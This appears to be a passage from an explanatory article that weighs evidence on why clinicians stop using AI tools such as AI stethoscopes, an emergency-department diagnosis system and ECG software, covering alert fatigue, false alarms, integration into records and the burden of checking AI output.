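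These figures don't prove that the device works, because nobody randomly assigned patients to be examined with it. Doctors usually use a heart device when they suspect a heart problem, and matching patients on their recorded characteristics can't fully account for suspicions the doctors didn't record. StatsChat adds that the researchers could link records for only about half of the people examined. Many accounts of the trial still treat the figures as proof that the device works and that only poor uptake held it back. Pillay calls the gap between potential and results "almost entirely an implementation problem".

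The randomised result allows a rough test of the larger figure. Its upper limit, 2% more heart failure than under usual care, corresponds to about 26 additional diagnoses among the 1,342. If the 12,725 examinations were all of different people with only the average risk for these practices, about 24 of them would have been diagnosed with heart failure within a year anyway. Multiplying that by 2.33 would add 32 diagnoses, which is already above the limit of 26. People with breathlessness or swollen ankles have a much higher risk than average, so a real doubling should have added many more than 32.

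Clinicians probably examined some patients more than once, and late examinations left little time for a diagnosis to follow. Both would lower the expected number. Even so, some and perhaps much of the apparent doubling probably reflects which patients clinicians chose to examine. The result for atrial fibrillation is easier to believe because the device records the heart's rhythm directly.

### Why did practices stop using it?

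Kelshiker told Medcalf that use declined in some practices because the device "added extra steps to routine care" and did not connect well with electronic records. Pillay reports that clinicians had to type the results into the record by hand and sometimes struggled to capture a clean signal. They ranked integration with the record above payment when asked what would most improve uptake.

The extra work of using the stethoscope came before clinicians had a result to consider and again when they had to file it, so none of it was verification. A supplier could remove the typing without changing how carefully anyone checks the output.

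Later blood tests or heart scans found no heart failure in two-thirds of the people the device had flagged for it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). For every correct flag, two other patients had a test that found no heart failure, and somebody had to arrange and explain those tests. This may have discouraged some practices, but the researchers didn't give it as a reason for the decline.

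### Use that fell as the shift went on

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study that provides hour-by-hour evidence from an emergency department in Haifa. The system studied, SHAKED, uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the software and one without.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use still fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within a shift, the odds that a physician opened the software dropped 28% with each additional hour (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If that rate held, a physician who opened it for half of her patients in the first hour would open it for about one in five after four more hours and one in 15 after eight.

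Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but hours on shift also correlate with crowding, handovers and patients whose diagnosis is already settled. The fall over four weeks needs a separate explanation, since physicians were presumably no more tired in the last week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have learned when the suggestions were worth reading. They hadn't simply given up on the software, since they were much more likely to use it when requesting a radiology consultation.

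They may also have noticed that the software changed little. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. The developers had claimed larger effects in July. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported their claim that the system had cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Admission time and total stay are different measures, so both accounts could be correct, but the comparison between units is stronger evidence.

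### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they accumulate, especially when many are false. Even a careful clinician can develop it. Suppose she sees 200 alerts, of which 20 are correct. If she dismisses every one unread, she is right nine times out of ten and saves the time it would take to read them. She won't learn of her mistakes quickly, because the 20 correct alerts look like the other 180, and the harm from ignoring them may appear months later in another department.

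Requiring a reason for each override can make this worse. If typing a reason takes 30 seconds, she will spend 90 minutes justifying her correct decisions to override the 180 false alerts. She will soon find a stock phrase that the software accepts, and the hospital will learn nothing about the tool from 180 identical explanations. Because accepting an alert requires no explanation, the rule also gives her a small incentive to follow a wrong one.

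A second stethoscope study shows that a more sensitive tool can also produce many more false alarms. In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze describes 357 patients aged 50 or over who were each examined for valve disease with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one. The AI device had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 86.9%, compared with 46.2% and 95.6% for the ordinary stethoscope. Of the 13 patients who had the disease, the AI device found 12 and the ordinary stethoscope found six. But the AI device also raised about 45 false alarms instead of 15, or five more for each additional patient it found.

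Only about one in five of the AI device's flags was therefore correct. In an interview with Hinze, Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation suggests using such devices on higher-risk patients. If one patient in five had valve disease, instead of one in 27, almost two flags in three would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Dougherty also notes that the small number of cases makes these estimates uncertain, that trained coordinators rather than doctors operated the device, and that several authors work or worked for its manufacturer.

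Low precision can't explain every ignored alert, however. Penda's clinicians often disregarded red alerts even though few were wrong. Those alerts were frequent, which may be tiring even when they are accurate. An override rate alone can't distinguish fatigue from good judgement, since overriding 90% of alerts is correct if 90% are wrong.

### A tool that clinicians didn't have to remember

Pillay contrasts the stethoscope trial with an American trial called EAGLE, which he says achieved near-complete uptake. In EAGLE, software analysed ECGs from routine care and added its result to the report, so nobody had to fetch a device or enter the result. It also alerted the clinician to consider an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

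*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports the outcome of that trial, completed in 2021. Among 22,641 patients of 120 primary care teams, clinicians diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% with the software and 1.6% without it. The number of echocardiograms did not differ significantly between the groups, so the software seems to have helped clinicians choose the right patients to scan.

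The contrast is a good argument for integration, but the trials also differed in country, equipment and how they selected patients. "Uptake" also meant different things in them, because a clinician has to choose to use a stethoscope, while software that runs on every ECG reaches full uptake as soon as the hospital switches it on. Similarly, after Penda switched to automatic checks, the advice reached every visit, but clinicians still decided how much of it to follow.

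### Errors that clinicians can see

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than they would alone. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Some clinicians show signs of it, such as the physicians who stopped using chart summaries after noticing apparent inaccuracies. But people have to notice an error for it to have this effect, and most physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't notice the AI's decline.

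Trust may therefore depend more on how noticeable a tool's errors are than on how much harm they do. A misspelt drug name in a summary is easier to spot than a missing diagnosis. With the AI stethoscope, a family doctor learns about a false alarm when the scan comes back normal. She may never hear about a patient the device wrongly cleared, or only after an emergency admission. A tool designed to err on the side of caution could lose her trust even when it works as intended.

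Telling clinicians beforehand how often a device's flags will be wrong might help. A doctor who knows that two out of three heart failure flags will be wrong has less reason to give up on the device after two false alarms.

### What do clinicians and patients want?

Clinicians seem to want AI to help with routine work, but they expect to have to supervise it. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany about agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out several steps by itself, such as arranging referrals and follow-up after a hospital stay. Participants hoped for less paperwork and better coordination, but also expected new work in monitoring the software, verifying what it had done and dealing with exceptions. Two of the study's themes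 are that automation "redistributes rather than removes work" and that clinicians would hand over actions but keep the responsibility.

These are mostly expectations about systems the participants had not yet used. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers wrote their questions with monitoring demands and loss of control already in mind, so it isn't surprising that both came up. The interviews show that clinicians expect oversight to be a burden, but not how heavy it would be or whether it would make them refuse the software.

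Users can still welcome a tool when they have to review its output. Strong and colleagues found 11 studies of AI for administrative work, such as drafting notes or suggesting billing codes, all of which required a person to review and sign off the output. Nine reported favourable results overall. In one, specialists treated the software's billing codes as a "rough draft" to correct. But only three of the 11 measured efficiency objectively, so satisfaction with these tools may not be good evidence that they save time.

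Patients' concerns go beyond whether a clinician has checked the output. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) questioned 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom considered themselves part of a minority or marginalised group. As an example, the researchers described DAISY, a triage robot for emergency departments. DAISY asks patients about their symptoms on a tablet, guides them through measuring their temperature and blood pressure, and suggests possible diagnoses and tests. A practitioner then approves, amends or rejects these suggestions.

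Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had concerns, including discrimination, poorer care and loss of autonomy. They thought responsibility for preventing these harms was shared but lay mainly with regulators. A practitioner's approval would do little to prevent some of them. Townsend and colleagues give the example of a triage robot that fails to recognise that a patient is hard of hearing or speaks with an accent. The practitioner might see only a list of symptoms, with no sign that some are wrong.

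Because the researchers chose participants to get a wide range of views, the study can't show what share of the public wants a clinician to check every output. Penda's trial surveyed more people, but it measured patient satisfaction. Among 826 patients, median satisfaction was the same whether or not the clinical officer had AI. The patients never saw the software's interface, so their ratings reflect the consultation more than any opinion of AI.

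### Is the burden of checking to blame?

None of these studies varied the amount of checking while keeping the tool the same, so they can't show that checking reduces adoption. TRICORDER randomly assigned the stethoscope itself, and the Haifa study compared a unit that had the software with one that didn't.

In TRICORDER, burden and poor workflow fit are largely the same thing, since typing a result into the record is extra work because the device doesn't connect to it. This supports the claim that extra work reduces use, particularly as clinicians ranked integration above payment, but not the narrower claim that verification reduces use.

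Weak evidence of benefit is a better rival explanation. Baydili and colleagues describe a trial at one hospital in which AI cut the share of stomach tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 participants at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection, and procedures took longer with the AI. An endoscopist could reasonably stop using such a system. The burden would matter only because the benefit is too small to justify it, and making the tool easier to use wouldn't make it worth using.

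Fear of liability could also put clinicians off, but these studies don't measure it. The Haifa study gives one reason to doubt that it explains everything, because a physician's legal position, the software's design and the evidence behind it all stay the same throughout a shift. Something that changes during the day must explain the hourly decline in use. Tiredness and lack of time are the obvious candidates, so this is the best evidence here that effort affects use. However, the effort was in opening the software and reading its suggestions, and physicians who never opened it had nothing to verify.

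Extra work probably reduces adoption, but nobody has shown that the work of checking alone does. A trial could separate the effect of checking from that of manual data entry by giving the same stethoscope to four groups of practices. Results would enter the record automatically in two groups and by hand in the other two. Within each pair, one group would have to document a check of every result and the other would not. The researchers would need to count missed errors as well as use, since clinicians may use a tool more simply because they have stopped checking it.
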